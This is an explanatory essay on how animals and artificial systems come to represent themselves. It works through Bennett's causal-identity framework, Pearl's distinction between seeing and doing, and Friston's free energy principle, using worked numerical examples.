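# How a system comes to represent itself, and whether it does so only when survival demands it

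## What does it mean for a system to represent itself?

Self-representation is a system's ability to carry and use information about itself as distinct from its surroundings. The system can be an animal, a robot or a computer program. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how simple a system can be and still have this ability.

A crawling worm is one of the simplest cases. As the worm starts to move, the soil presses on touch receptors along its skin. The worm would shrink back if a tremor or a bird's beak pressed on the same receptors, but it does not shrink back from its own crawling. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, quoted in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, concluded that the worm's nervous system discounts touch caused by the worm's own movement. The receptors cannot do this alone because, as *Consciousness in active inference* points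 out, a receptor responds the same way whatever sets it off. Something further inside has to register whether the worm moved.

That something might be very simple. A nerve signal that damps the withdrawal reflex whenever the crawling muscles contract would be enough, and the worm would not need an internal picture of itself. Some writers would call this a self of a sort. Others require much more, though the disagreement is partly about terminology.

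### The terms

A *world model* is an internal structure that a system uses to predict how its surroundings change, including in response to its actions. A *generative model* is a probability model of how hidden causes produce a system's sensations. The neuroscientist Karl Friston relies heavily on generative models, and Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, builds them from two parts: prior beliefs about the causes, p(c), and a likelihood, p(s | c), which gives the probability of a sensation s if the cause is c. Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards, from sensation to cause:

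p(c | s) = p(s | c) p(c) / p(s)

For the worm, s is pressure on the skin and c is either "I crawled" or "something touched me". Both causes make the pressure likely, so the best guess depends on the prior. A command to the crawling muscles makes "I crawled" far more probable before any pressure arrives. The formula only describes a good guess, and the worm need not do the arithmetic. Generative models and world models overlap but are not the same. A program that infers the objects in a single photograph may use a generative model, but it has no world model in the sense above because it doesn't predict change.

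A system has *self-distinction* if it processes what it causes or is in any way differently from everything else. The worm meets this minimal standard, but an animal can constantly change its own sensory input without meeting it. A jellyfish has small gravity organs that register tilt, which may come from its own swimming or from a wave. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, note that an animal can right itself without telling these apart, though doing so would allow finer control. They nonetheless credit simple animals with a "body-self", which needs no complex brain. By this they mean a way of organising movement, sensing and body shape so that the animal acts as one unit.

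A *self-model* is a part of a world model that stands for the system itself. It is explicit if it is a separate component that can be reused, and implicit if it is only spread through the system's dispositions. For example, a robot's software might store the length of its arm in one place and use that entry when the robot reaches for a shelf, squeezes through a door or checks itself for damage. That entry is a small explicit self-model. Another robot might learn to reach for shelves by trial and error until the length of its arm has shaped all its habits, though the length is not stored anywhere. Its self-model is implicit. If both robots were given longer arms, an engineer could adjust all of the first robot's skills by correcting one number, but the second robot would have to learn each skill again.

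*Self-awareness* is a system's representation of itself as itself. The entry on self-consciousness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains "as itself" through the example of Oedipus, who knew that the slayer of Laius would meet a terrible fate. Oedipus was the slayer, so he knew something about himself without realising it. His behaviour changed only when he discovered that he was the slayer. Similarly, a warehouse robot might track every machine on the floor, including its own body, on a map that doesn't show which machine is itself.

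Authors differ on how much more self-awareness takes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry is sympathetic to the idea that self-awareness comes in degrees, starting with perception that carries information about the perceiver's own position. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett sets a higher threshold in *No Selves, No Consciousness* (2026), where he ties self-awareness to a model of how someone else models oneself.

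Most of the authors here use *consciousness* to mean that there is something it is like to be a given creature, a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) calls this phenomenal consciousness and distinguishes it from access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning and report. Friston's glossary defines consciousness much more broadly, as a process of inference. None of these definitions equates consciousness with having a self-model, so inferring one from the other requires an argument.

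### A thermostat, a chess program and an insect

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A household thermostat compares the temperature with a set point and switches a heater. Bennett and colleagues use it as their example of a device that processes information although there is presumably nothing it is like to be one. It also has no world model, because it switches the heater without predicting that this will warm the room. The engineer made that prediction. The thermostat affects the temperature it senses, but it has no self-distinction, because 19 degrees from the heater and 19 degrees from the afternoon sun put the switch in the same position.

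A conventional chess program has an excellent model of a very small world, the chess game. For each legal move, it computes the resulting position, then the opponent's possible replies, then its own answers to those. It chooses the move with the highest score on its own turns and assumes the opponent will choose the one with the lowest. The program therefore processes what it does differently from what happens to it, which counts as self-distinction.

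It is harder to say whether the program has a self-model. The label "White" stands for a side in the game, and the same code plays Black if the players swap colours. The positions the program examines don't include the computer it runs on, which might overheat or lose power. One could call the label a very thin self-model, but it would be a stretch to say that the program uses it to represent anything *as itself*.

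When a fly turns, the whole visual scene slides across its eyes, much as it does when a gust spins the fly. In *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) describe how the insect brain distinguishes the two by using a copy of the motor command to predict the visual effect of the turn and cancel it. A region called the central complex can also keep track of the insect's heading for a while after a landmark is out of view, which suggests at least an elementary world model.

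An insect's behaviour can also reflect the size of its own body. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, review an experiment in which bumblebees of different sizes met gaps of different widths. Large bees refused gaps that their smaller nestmates flew through, and bees changed how they flew to avoid a collision when a gap was only just wide enough. The experiment doesn't show whether a bee has anything like the explicit entry in the robot's software, or whether its way of flying is merely adjusted to its wingspan.

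Klein and Barron do not attribute self-awareness to insects. They think an insect represents the world "from here", with its own position as the origin of the map, but that this does not amount to representing itself as a self. They also think insects probably have experiences. If they are right on both counts, consciousness does not require self-awareness. Chittka and colleagues are sympathetic to insect consciousness but grant that there can be no formal certainty about it yet.

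### Seeing and doing

The problem the worm and the fly both face has an exact counterpart in the theory of causation, which distinguishes *observation*, learning that a variable has a value, from *intervention*, setting that value by acting. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes an intervention as do(X = x). The probability of y given that one has seen x, P(y | x), can be very different from the probability of y given that one has brought x about, P(y | do(x)).

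Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, offer a doorbell as an illustration, and it is easy to put made-up numbers on it. Say that in any given minute there is a caller at the door with probability 0.01, that callers always ring, and that a wiring fault sets off the chime in one in a thousand of the remaining minutes. Somebody sitting indoors hears the chime. Then

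P(caller | chime) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

Now the same person goes out and presses the button. The chime sounds exactly as before, but a finger has replaced its usual causes, so the sound carries no news about callers:

P(caller | do(chime)) = P(caller) = 0.01

Seeing and doing do not always differ like this. Because callers cause chimes, a chime is equally likely whether a caller happens to turn up or the householder sends a friend to call. They differ when two things occur together for some reason other than the first causing the second.

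The chime sounds the same in the 0.91 case and the 0.01 case. A system that records only "chime" can't distinguish the two situations, and it will be badly wrong in one of them. It needs further internal information that marks the event as self-caused, called an *intervention tag*. The tag can be a single yes or no, which is much less than a self-model, though a self-model might develop from it. Bennett argues that an organism needs such a tag if it would choose better by treating the two situations differently.

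A tag is harder to detect from the outside than to define, as a dispute about rats shows. Blaisdell and colleagues taught rats that a light came before a tone and, in separate trials, that the same light came before food. A rat that later heard the tone might infer that the light had come on and check the food trough. The experimenters then gave some of the rats a lever that produced the tone. These rats checked the trough less often than rats that heard the same tones regardless of what they did, as a reasoner that distinguished P(food | tone) from P(food | do(tone)) should. Blaisdell and colleagues took this as evidence of causal reasoning, but Dwyer and colleagues replied that the rats checked less often because they were busy with the lever.

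Bowers and Timberlake repeated the experiment with twenty rats, recording several behaviours in two-second steps, and found patterns that neither explanation predicted. They suggest that a hungry rat grabs the lever when its motivation to feed peaks, so it is already in a different state when the tone starts. They still accept that the behaviour fits what probability theory predicts. An animal can therefore act in line with the difference between seeing and doing even though the mechanism is uncertain, and the same caution applies to machines.

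### Two claims about the self

The *attribution claim* is that self-awareness consists in, or begins with, attributing causes to one's own body. Chittka and colleagues give the example of a fist appearing in front of your face. If you have just raised your hand to look at your knuckles, there is no need for alarm, but otherwise you may be under attack.

*AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) describes a version for machines, in which an infant machine keeps an inner sketch of its world. When the machine finds that it can move its left leg at will, it labels its sketch of the leg SELF. It may also label its sketch of its mother SELF, because she tends to respond to its wishes, and it removes that label once it discovers that she does not always do so.

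If self-awareness consists in attribution, a worm that discounts its own touch already has most of what self-awareness requires. But if attribution is only the beginning, the worm has taken one step, and the interesting question is what the other steps are.

The *need claim* is that a self-model arises only when survival, or some goal, requires it. Bennett and colleagues contrast a single cell with a housefly. The cell's hard-wired response to glucose serves it well enough without any representation of glucose or of itself, but the housefly could not navigate without distinguishing its own movement from movement in its surroundings. The claim makes need a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, since a creature might badly need a self-model and lack the machinery to form one.

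Either claim could be true without the other. An engineer might build a robot that learns to pick out its own arm on camera, only for a demonstration. If that robot has the beginnings of self-awareness, the attribution claim stands but the need claim is doubtful. If self-awareness instead starts with seeing oneself through the eyes of others, and has little to do with moving one's limbs, the attribution claim is false. It could still be true that only creatures with a use for a self-model ever get one.

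Bennett holds versions of both. In The Conversation in 2023, he argued that a machine that learns "I caused it to happen" must construct a concept of "I", and added that human consciousness is a broader matter. He, Welsh and Ciaunica call what a party's interventions share and mere observations lack its *causal identity*, and say a party has one only if fitness demands it. Bennett later states the benefit in terms of expected utility, which need not involve survival.

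Friston starts from a theory in which anything that continues to exist can be described as keeping its sensory surprise low. He holds that a creature that moves about is self-conscious if and only if it models the consequences of its actions, so he counts a vegan as self-conscious but not a virus. He also suggests that self-consciousness may emerge only when the question "did I cause that or did you?" arises, and he asks, without settling it, whether a creature with no grasp of other minds would need the hypothesis of a self. This is close to the claim that a system represents itself only when survival demands it, except that the need comes from the presence of others rather than from danger.

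For artificial agents, it matters whether only survival or any goal can lead a system to form a self-model. If only survival can, a program that cannot die has no reason to form one, and its fluent use of "I" may be just a habit picked up from human text. If any goal can, training an agent to finish long tasks could produce a self-model that nobody designed. The attribution claim matters in routine work, where an agent that finds a file changed has to know whether it made the change itself, or it will draw the wrong conclusion about who else has been working on the file.

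Some authors think that neither point bears on whether a system is a subject. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that a subject is a continuing physical process that cannot escape the results of its own responses, in the way that an injury limits what a body can do next. On this view, merely containing information about a self does not make a system a subject.

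## How can a system learn that it caused something?

An engineer can give a robot an intervention tag by having its software log each command to the motors. Learning the tag from experience is harder, because sensations do not arrive labelled "mine". Bennett proposes that a learner can find its own causal identity by comparing its interventions with its observations. Since 2023 he has developed this idea in Stack Theory, a formal framework that starts without variables, objects or a self.

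### The raincoat

Bennett (2023), in *Emergent Causality and the Foundation of Consciousness*, begins with an imaginary man, Larry. A learner has seen Larry in his raincoat only when it rained, and has seen rain only when Larry had his raincoat on. With C for "Larry put on a raincoat" and R for "it rained", the learner's experience gives

P(R | C) = 1

Now suppose the learner wants rain. If it takes the formula as a recipe, it will force Larry into the coat and wait. (In a later version by Bennett and colleagues, Bob does this to Alice at gunpoint.) The coat has no influence on the weather, so

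P(R | do(C)) = P(R)

As with the doorbell, the learner has mistaken seeing for doing.

More data will not help a learner that keeps confusing the days when it forced the coat on Larry with the days when he chose to wear it. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. The learner forces the coat on Larry on 20 days picked at random, 6 of them rainy. On the other 80 days Larry dresses himself, and he wears the coat only on the 24 rainy ones. He wears the coat on 44 days in all, and it rains on 30 of them, so a learner that pools these days estimates the chance of rain, given a coat, at 30/44, or about 0.68. The correct figure is 1 when Larry chose the coat and 0.3 when the learner forced it on him.

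Pearl's do-operator keeps the cases apart, but it represents someone reaching into the system from outside. That suits a statistician who already knows who is intervening. It doesn't suit a learner that has yet to find out that it is one of the things in the world. Bennett therefore replaces the operator with an ordinary variable, a device he credits to the statistician Philip Dawid. Let A be true when the learner forces the coat on Larry. Then P(C | A) = 1, and when A is false Larry dresses as he always did. The two cases now come apart by plain conditioning:

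P(R | C, A) = P(R), but P(R | C, not A) = 1

The causal diagram now includes the actor, but someone still has to put A there. Most methods of causal learning start from a list of variables and search for the causal relations between them. Bennett and colleagues instead take the causal relation as given and search for an object that fits it. This search has to start from something finer-grained than variables.

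### States, statements and weakness

Let Φ be a set of *states*, the mutually exclusive ways the environment could be. Any set of states is a *program*, which is true if the present state belongs to it. For instance, the program "it is raining" is the set of all rainy states. A *vocabulary* v is a finite set of programs that represents the distinctions a particular body can register or produce.

A *statement* is a bundle of vocabulary items that can all be true together:

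L(v) = { l ⊆ v : some state belongs to every program in l }

The *extension* of a statement l is the set of all statements that include it, counting l itself. These are its completions, the ways of adding detail without contradiction. The *weakness* of l is the number of completions:

E(l) = { y ∈ L(v) : l ⊆ y }  and  w(l) = |E(l)|

The more a statement leaves open, the weaker it is, so "something is moving" is weaker than "a red bus is turning left". Bennett renamed weakness "freedom" in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (August 2026) because, he writes, people hated the old name.

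In these terms the effect on Larry is a statement c, "the coat is on", and the learner's intervention is a larger statement a. Nobody can be forcing a coat on Larry unless the coat is on, so c ⊆ a. Subtracting one from the other gives

i = a − c

The remainder i is whatever the learner's body registers during the intervention apart from the coat, such as strain in its arms. In the 2023 paper, any non-empty part of i may serve as an identity for whoever intervened. If i is empty, the learner can't distinguish forcing a coat from seeing one.

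The 2026 definition covers many episodes at once. Bennett starts with a set INT of intervention episodes and a set OBS of observation episodes, all of them statements in the learner's language. A statement k is a candidate if

k ⊆ I for every I in INT, and k ⊄ O for every O in OBS

The causal identity is the weakest candidate. If several candidates tie for weakest, it is the one with the fewest items. When the interventions are the learner's own, the causal identity is the learner's *first-order self*.

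### A learner with four words

In this example, the learner has a vocabulary of four items: *coat* (Larry's coat is on), *rain*, *lamp* (a lamp is lit) and *effort* (the learner's arms are straining). It has been through four episodes.

| Episode | Items that were true |
|---|---|
| Intervention 1 | coat, effort, lamp |
| Intervention 2 | coat, effort, rain |
| Observation 1 | coat, rain, lamp |
| Observation 2 | coat, rain |

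The interventions share only *coat* and *effort*, so a candidate can contain only those items. The empty statement fails because it is part of every episode, and {coat} fails because the coat was on in both observations. That leaves {effort} and {coat, effort}. If the four items can occur in any combination, 8 of the language's 16 statements include *effort* and 4 include both *coat* and *effort*. {effort} is the weaker candidate because more statements include it, so it is the learner's first-order self.

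The 2023 definition was looser. Subtracting the coat from the first intervention leaves {effort, lamp}, and under that definition {lamp} alone could be the learner's identity, even though the lamp was also lit while the learner was only watching. Comparing all the episodes rules out {lamp}.

Without *effort* in the vocabulary, as if the learner had no feeling in its arms, the interventions become {coat, lamp} and {coat, rain}. They share only the coat, which both observations include, so no candidate exists. The second intervention is also now the same statement as the second observation. However well the learner reasons, its body gives it no way to distinguish intervening from observing. The body must be able to supply this distinction, which Bennett and colleagues call the scale precondition. Their second precondition is that the learner must have an incentive to draw the distinction.

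A causal identity can also miss some of what a learner does. Suppose the vocabulary had one item for strain in the left arm and another for strain in the right, and the learner intervened once with each arm. No single statement would mark both interventions. Bennett suggests that such a system might construct several unconnected identities for itself and attribute different intentions to each.

The same method works for other parties. If Harvey forces the coat on Larry while the learner looks on, the learner can subtract the coat from what it saw and keep the remainder as an identity for Harvey. An ideal learner would do this for anything that affects its success, including tools and the weather. Bennett compares this to the human habit of ascribing intentions to the sea. One of these identities is a *self* only because the learner caused the episodes behind it.

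The definition has a problem, because it requires somebody to have already sorted the episodes into interventions and observations. I labelled the rows of the table, but a learner that could label them would already have the tag it was looking for. Nothing in the definition favours muscles over lamps, so {lamp} would have tied with {effort} if the lamp had been lit in both interventions and neither observation.

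The AI researcher Pedro Ortega had independently run into the same difficulty earlier. In *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014), he wrote that interventions mark the events a subject attributes to itself, and that without them its life would be like a film with no recognisable protagonist. He left open what criterion a subject uses to treat an event as an action, and whether it has to learn that criterion.

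Bennett's answer is that a learner can use success and failure to sort the episodes. A learner that predicts rain whenever a coat is worn is wrong in the first intervention, when the coat was on and the sky was clear. It can correct the prediction only by finding something that distinguishes such episodes. The sorting is rough at first, because a learner that checks only its forecasts will count the second intervention, which happened to fall on a wet day, as another success.

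### Is tagging unavoidable?

Ortega also asked whether a subject gains anything by distinguishing itself from the world, and one of his examples shows a gain. An extraterrestrial visitor finds a barometer and doesn't know whether the weather moves the mercury or the mercury changes the weather. In this example, low mercury usually accompanies sunshine. Both hypotheses fit the visitor's observations equally well, so the visitor gives each a probability of 1/2, and further observation won't change that.

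Then the visitor sets the mercury low by hand, and it rains. If the mercury made the weather, rain had only a 1/4 chance. If the weather moves the mercury, the visitor's meddling made no difference and rain kept its usual chance of 1/2. By Bayes' rule,

P(weather moves mercury) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 2/3

A visitor who forgot who had set the mercury would stay at 1/2. The visitor also needed the two causal hypotheses, so the tag alone is not enough. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), which addresses the same problem in sequence models, stresses that evaluating an intervention requires knowing the causal structure.

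Bennett's 2026 paper proves a theorem about an organism that updates an internal state after each episode and uses that state to choose its actions. If the organism can improve its expected utility by responding differently to self-generated and observed episodes, even when their content is the same in its own language, then its internal state must encode an intervention tag.

Suppose the organism's state encoded no tag distinguishing episodes it generated from those it observed. A self-generated episode and an observed one with the same content would then leave it in the same state. Since its actions depend only on its state, it would act the same way after both, and could not gain the improvement that comes from acting differently.

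A made-up case shows what the premise requires. The learner has washing on the line. Bringing it in takes 1 unit of effort, and dealing with it after rain has soaked it takes 2. When Larry chose his coat, rain is certain, so the learner should bring the washing in. When the learner forced the coat on him, the chance of rain is 0.3, so leaving the washing out takes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units on average, which is better than 1. If both kinds of episode are equally common, a learner with a tag spends 0.8 units on average. A learner without one does best by bringing the washing in every time, which takes 1 unit. But if soaked washing takes 4 units, leaving it out after a forced coat takes 1.2 on average, so both learners should bring it in every time and the tag gives no advantage.

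Nearly all of the theorem's content is therefore in its premise. The same proof would show that an organism that benefits from treating Tuesdays differently must encode whether it is Tuesday. The word "can" is also ambiguous, because an organism that would do better with a tag may lack one and do worse. The theorem applies only to an organism that actually obtains the benefit, and it gives no reason to think that such organisms are common or that their tags contain more than one bit.

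It is still useful in experiments. If an animal or a program uses the difference between matched episodes, something inside it must encode that difference. Matching the episodes is the hard part, as the dispute about rats and levers showed.

The theorem also doesn't fit the definition of causal identity neatly. It concerns episodes whose content is the same in the learner's language, whereas a causal identity is content that differs. In the example without *effort*, the second intervention and the second observation were the same statement. A learner that still responded to them differently would have a tag but no causal identity. Bennett and colleagues join the two ideas by treating the shared content as only part of the episode. Adding {effort} to {coat} gives a statement that is true in every intervention and no observation, so it functions as do(coat). This is a sensible way to build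 a tag, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will find it.

A companion theorem shows that the first-order self contains nothing unnecessary. Any smaller candidate inside it would have all the same completions and at least one more, itself. That candidate would be weaker, so the learner would have chosen it instead.

### Why the weakest rule and not the shortest?

In the four-word example, {effort} was both the weakest candidate and the shortest. If n items can occur in any combination, a statement of m items has 2^(n − m) completions, so a shorter statement is always weaker. The weakest and shortest candidates can differ only when some items exclude others.

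Suppose the learner wore gloves and felt effort in its arms and pressure on its hands during both of its interventions. It has also felt effort while only observing, because it was stretching as Larry dressed himself, and another time it felt pressure because a dog leaned on its hand. Neither feeling alone can therefore serve as a tag, which leaves two minimal candidates: {gloves} and {effort, pressure}.

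Suppose the vocabulary also contains *coat*, *rain*, *sandals*, *shorts* and *sunglasses*, and the learner never wears gloves with any of the three summer items. If all other combinations are possible, {gloves} has 16 completions and {effort, pressure} has 36. A learner that prefers short rules will identify itself by its gloves and fail to recognize itself in summer clothes, whereas one that prefers weak rules will use {effort, pressure} and avoid this error.

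The preference for short hypotheses descends from Ockham's razor and underlies AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, objects that length is a property of a hypothesis's form. For example, "All things are blue crabs" is short but rules out almost everything. He proposes his own razor: "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

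His proof concerns a learner that has seen part of a task and wants a hypothesis that will hold for a larger task. Let there be N possible completions outside the part it has seen, and let the hypothesis permit n of them. Bennett treats every subset of the N as an equally likely set of further demands, and there are 2^N subsets. The hypothesis can meet the demands if they all fall among the n that it permits, so

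P(the hypothesis generalises) = 2^n / 2^N

With ten unseen completions, a hypothesis that permits eight of them has a probability of 1/4, and one that permits five has a probability of 1/32, regardless of length.

The formalism seems to have attracted little outside criticism so far, and Bennett himself calls it "a fairly obscure theory". But *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a well-known obstacle to proofs that start from a uniform prior. Suppose a learner considers all functions from a set of inputs to k possible outputs equally likely. After it has seen the outputs for some inputs, the functions that still fit are divided evenly among the k possible outputs at any unseen input, so each output there has the same probability, 1/k, as before the learner saw anything.

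Bennett's proof avoids this result by counting a hypothesis as successful if it permits everything the larger task requires, even if it also permits incorrect decisions. His own definition of a correct hypothesis is stricter, requiring it to permit exactly the correct decisions among those available in the task. Under this definition, each hypothesis matches exactly one set of correct decisions for any given set of situations. Every hypothesis therefore fits equally many tasks, and a uniform prior over tasks favours none of them.

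So whether weakness is a good guide depends on which mistakes are harmful. A self-tag that is too specific misses some of the learner's own actions, while one that is too permissive includes events the learner didn't cause, as {effort} would if the learner stretched while Larry dressed himself.

Bennett also argues that a rule's weakness, unlike its length, does not depend on the choice of encoding. That holds for different ways of writing a rule in one vocabulary, but weakness does depend on the vocabulary. If we add *scarf* and *boots* to the glove example, and they go with gloves but not with summer clothes, the count for {effort, pressure} rises to 60 and the count for {gloves} to 64. The weakest rule now identifies the learner by its gloves. Bennett could reply that a vocabulary is a body, not a notation, and that different bodies should draw different distinctions. Even so, adding words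 for two garments would have changed how the learner represents itself.

### Testing the selection rule

Bennett first compared preferring the weakest hypothesis with preferring the shortest on binary arithmetic. A program saw some of the 16 possible sums, each a string of four input bits and four output bits, and had to recover the rest. With 14 examples of addition, the weakest hypothesis recovered the full set in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%. With 6 examples, the figures were 11% and 10%, a difference well within the margin of error. With 14 examples of multiplication, they were 46% and 21%.

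The first experiment in Bennett's 2026 paper is closer to the question of the self. It is a Monte Carlo experiment, which averages over many randomly generated artificial worlds, each with 32 to 64 states and a vocabulary of 9 to 13 items. The correct "self policy" is a pair of items, j and k, but a third item, z, accompanies them in the training data, so the rules {z} and {j, k} fit that data equally well, like the gloves and the pair of bodily feelings. One selector picks the weakest rule that fits, another picks the shortest, and a third picks at random.

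The weakest and shortest rules differed on about 31% of tasks. Bennett measured the regret from a poor choice in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the rule will generalise.

| Measure | Weakest | Shortest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, uniform prior | 0 | 13.0 | 70.1 |
| Regret, non-uniform prior | 0.225 | 7.27 | 38.1 |
| Best available choice, non-uniform prior | 92% | 70% | 8% |

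Thirteen bits is a factor of about 8,000. The zero in the first row follows from the theorem, which says the weakest rule is best under the uniform prior. That row measures how much worse the preference for short rules does if the theorem's assumptions hold. The non-uniform prior is a more informative test, because it makes some unseen constraints more likely than others, so another rule can beat the weakest one. The weakest rule lost by only 0.225 bits, a factor of about 1.17.

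Bennett states in advance that the result would count as a failure if the two preferences led to the same choice on most tasks, or if the gap in regret vanished. The gap did not vanish, but the preferences led to the same choice on about 69% of tasks, so read literally, the experiment met the first condition for failure. The more natural conclusion is that which preference a system uses matters in a minority of cases, and can matter enormously in those.

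The experiment tests a rule for selecting hypotheses under assumed priors. Nothing in it acts, has a body or has to discover which events it caused. The training data are already sorted, and "self policy" is a name for the pair j and k, so renaming the pair would not change the results. Bennett acknowledges that the experiment is structured and that its learner does not have to learn its own vocabulary.

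Bennett's August 2026 paper applies the selection rule to neural networks that generate outputs. He trained pools of these networks with a method that draws several candidate outputs at each step and corrects only the one closest to the example. He then chose a network from each pool, either by its score on validation data or by its freedom, and tested it under changed conditions. Choosing by freedom did better in 29 of 30 cases, with the help of unlabelled contexts from the broader task. This is better evidence that weakness can guide learning outside toy worlds. It isn't evidence about how a system represents itself, because these networks only produce outputs for comparison with examples and never have to separate their own effects from anyone else's.

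## How does the free energy principle derive a self from prediction?

Bennett's learner begins to distinguish itself from the world when doing so is useful. Friston asks a more basic question, which is what a thing must be doing if it continues to exist. He uses his answer, the *free energy principle*, to argue from existence to prediction and then to a self, though the later steps need assumptions that the earlier ones do not supply.

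### From an oil drop to self-evidencing

Friston's theory covers things that keep returning to the same small set of conditions. He illustrates this with a drop of oil and a drop of ink in water. The oil drop stays about the same width when measured every three minutes, but after three minutes the ink has dispersed and can't be measured. The oil drop is a dull example of something the theory covers. A person keeps returning to the same conditions by getting up, brushing their teeth, drinking coffee and going to work.

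The conditions a thing keeps returning to are the ones in which one would expect to find it. Information theory measures how unexpected a sensation s is by its *surprise*:

−ln p(s | m)

Here m is a model that gives the probability of each sensation for a system of that kind. Demekas, Parr and Friston (2020), in *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition*, give the example of a fish, which is in a much more surprising state on land than in water. If a living fish senses water 999 times in 1,000 and air once, water has a surprise of 0.001 and air has a surprise of 6.9. The number measures how rare the sensation is, not whether the fish feels startled. A fish that was often in high-surprise states would soon die, so the fish that survive are those whose surprise is low on average. In Friston's theory, persisting and minimising surprise are the same thing.

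Calculating surprise directly means adding up the contributions of every possible cause of a sensation, which is usually impractical. *Free energy* is easier to calculate and is never lower than surprise. If q(c) is the system's current guess about the causes, then

F = D[q(c) ‖ p(c | s)] − ln p(s | m)

The term D, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from the answer Bayes' rule would give. It is zero for a perfect guess and positive for any other, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise. The right-hand side also equals the average, under q, of ln q(c) − ln p(s, c). Computing this average requires only the guess, the prior and the likelihood.

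In an example with made-up numbers, the worm is either crawling, with prior probability 0.8, or being touched, with prior probability 0.2. Crawling presses on a particular receptor half the time, and a touch always does. The probability of pressure is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and the surprise of feeling it is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the worm is crawling, given the pressure, is 2/3.

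| Guess that the worm was crawling | Divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.92 |

A better guess brings free energy down to 0.51 but no lower. To go below that, the worm has to act to change what it senses. Friston therefore treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the same quantity, and calls the combination *active inference*.

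All this assumes that one can say where the system ends. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, divide the world into external, sensory, active and internal states. In a single cell, the surface of the membrane is sensory, the filaments that move the cell are active, and the rest of the interior is internal. The sensory and active states together form a *Markov blanket*. Anyone who knew the full history of the blanket would learn nothing more about the inside by looking outside, or about the outside by looking in:

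p(external, internal | blanket) = p(external | blanket) × p(internal | blanket)

Each history of the blanket has a corresponding most likely history of the inside and a probability distribution over what is happening outside. If different blanket histories always have different most likely internal histories, one can read the inside as encoding a belief about the outside, where "belief" means only a probability distribution. For example, if a cell's chemistry takes a certain form only when sugar is probably nearby, a biologist can read that chemistry as a belief that sugar is nearby.

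Statisticians call p(s | m) the *evidence* for model m, so low surprise means high evidence. If the model is the system itself, the system gathers evidence for its own existence by persisting. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy calls this *self-evidencing*.

The "self" in this word is like the one in "self-cleaning oven", which cleans itself without representing itself. As Demekas and colleagues point out, a blanket separates self from non-self, but that does not mean the internal states represent themselves as internal. A system has a self in the richer sense only if its generative model includes "self" as a hypothesis, and they suspect that a virus's model does not.

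### A model that reaches into the future

Friston's own addition is that the model needs depth in time. The effects of an action come after it, so a system can infer them only if its model extends into the future. Such a model covers several possible futures, depending on what the system does now. Friston argues that the system will select the action after which it expects the least surprise. Expected surprise is a measure of uncertainty, so a system that follows this rule will seek information as well as safety. Turning on the light in a dark room reduces uncertainty, and looking away from the sun avoids a harmful surprise.

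This is the difference between the virus and the vegan. Natural selection works among many viruses in the present, keeping those that suit their surroundings. A single vegan can select internally, by imagining several dinners and rejecting most of them before acting. Friston concludes that agency and self are inherent in this second kind of selection. For the same reason, he denies that evolution is conscious, although he describes it as a process of inference.

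His proof that such systems minimise expected surprise is that systems that selected other actions could not exist, but this skips a step. To exist, a creature may need to act in ways that keep surprise low on average, but reflexes can do this without forecasting, and a creature that plans can survive a few bad plans. The proof gives a rule for creatures that look ahead, but doesn't show that a creature must look ahead to last.

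A simulation by Friston and colleagues shows that a forward-looking model may contain little of a self. The simulated agent had to work out whether a picture of a face was upright, upside down or rotated. It made eight eye movements, each to the spot that promised the most information, and was less likely to return to spots it had just looked at. Its model therefore included the consequences of its own actions, but all three hypotheses were about the picture. The nearest thing to a self was a pair of variables for the eye's vertical and horizontal movements, comparable to the arm length stored in a robot's software.

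A chess program looks much further ahead than this, and its model leaves out the computer it runs on. A model that looks ahead can represent "what happens if I do this", but the "I" may only be a placeholder for the next move.

### The self as a common cause

Several writers treat the self as the best explanation of many sensations at once. Suppose that within one second a person sees a hand jerk, feels a jerk in the muscles and hears a cup fall over. If these had separate causes, each with a probability of 1 in 100 in any given second, the probability of all three would be 1 in a million. Now suppose that a single event, the movement of the person's own arm, has a probability of 1 in 100 and produces each sensation with probability 0.9. The probability of all three is then about 0.0073, over 7,000 times higher. A brain that compares explanations by their evidence should strongly prefer the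 single cause.

*Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* (Limanowski and Blankenburg, 2013) describes a hierarchy with a minimal self at the top, as the single modelled cause of the sensations. Features such as the body's location and the first-person perspective are below it, and the separate senses are at the bottom. Predictions pass down the hierarchy and prediction errors pass up. *Seven computations of the social brain* (Molapour, Hagan and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes the self as the most probable cause of signals from the outside world, the internal organs, and the muscles and joints.

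The estimate can be wrong, because the selected model only has to account for the signals better than the alternatives do. Friston quotes Apps and Tsakiris (2014), who hold that the brain treats one's body as whatever is most likely to be "me". This would help explain why a rubber hand can come to feel like one's own when someone strokes it in time with the hidden real one.

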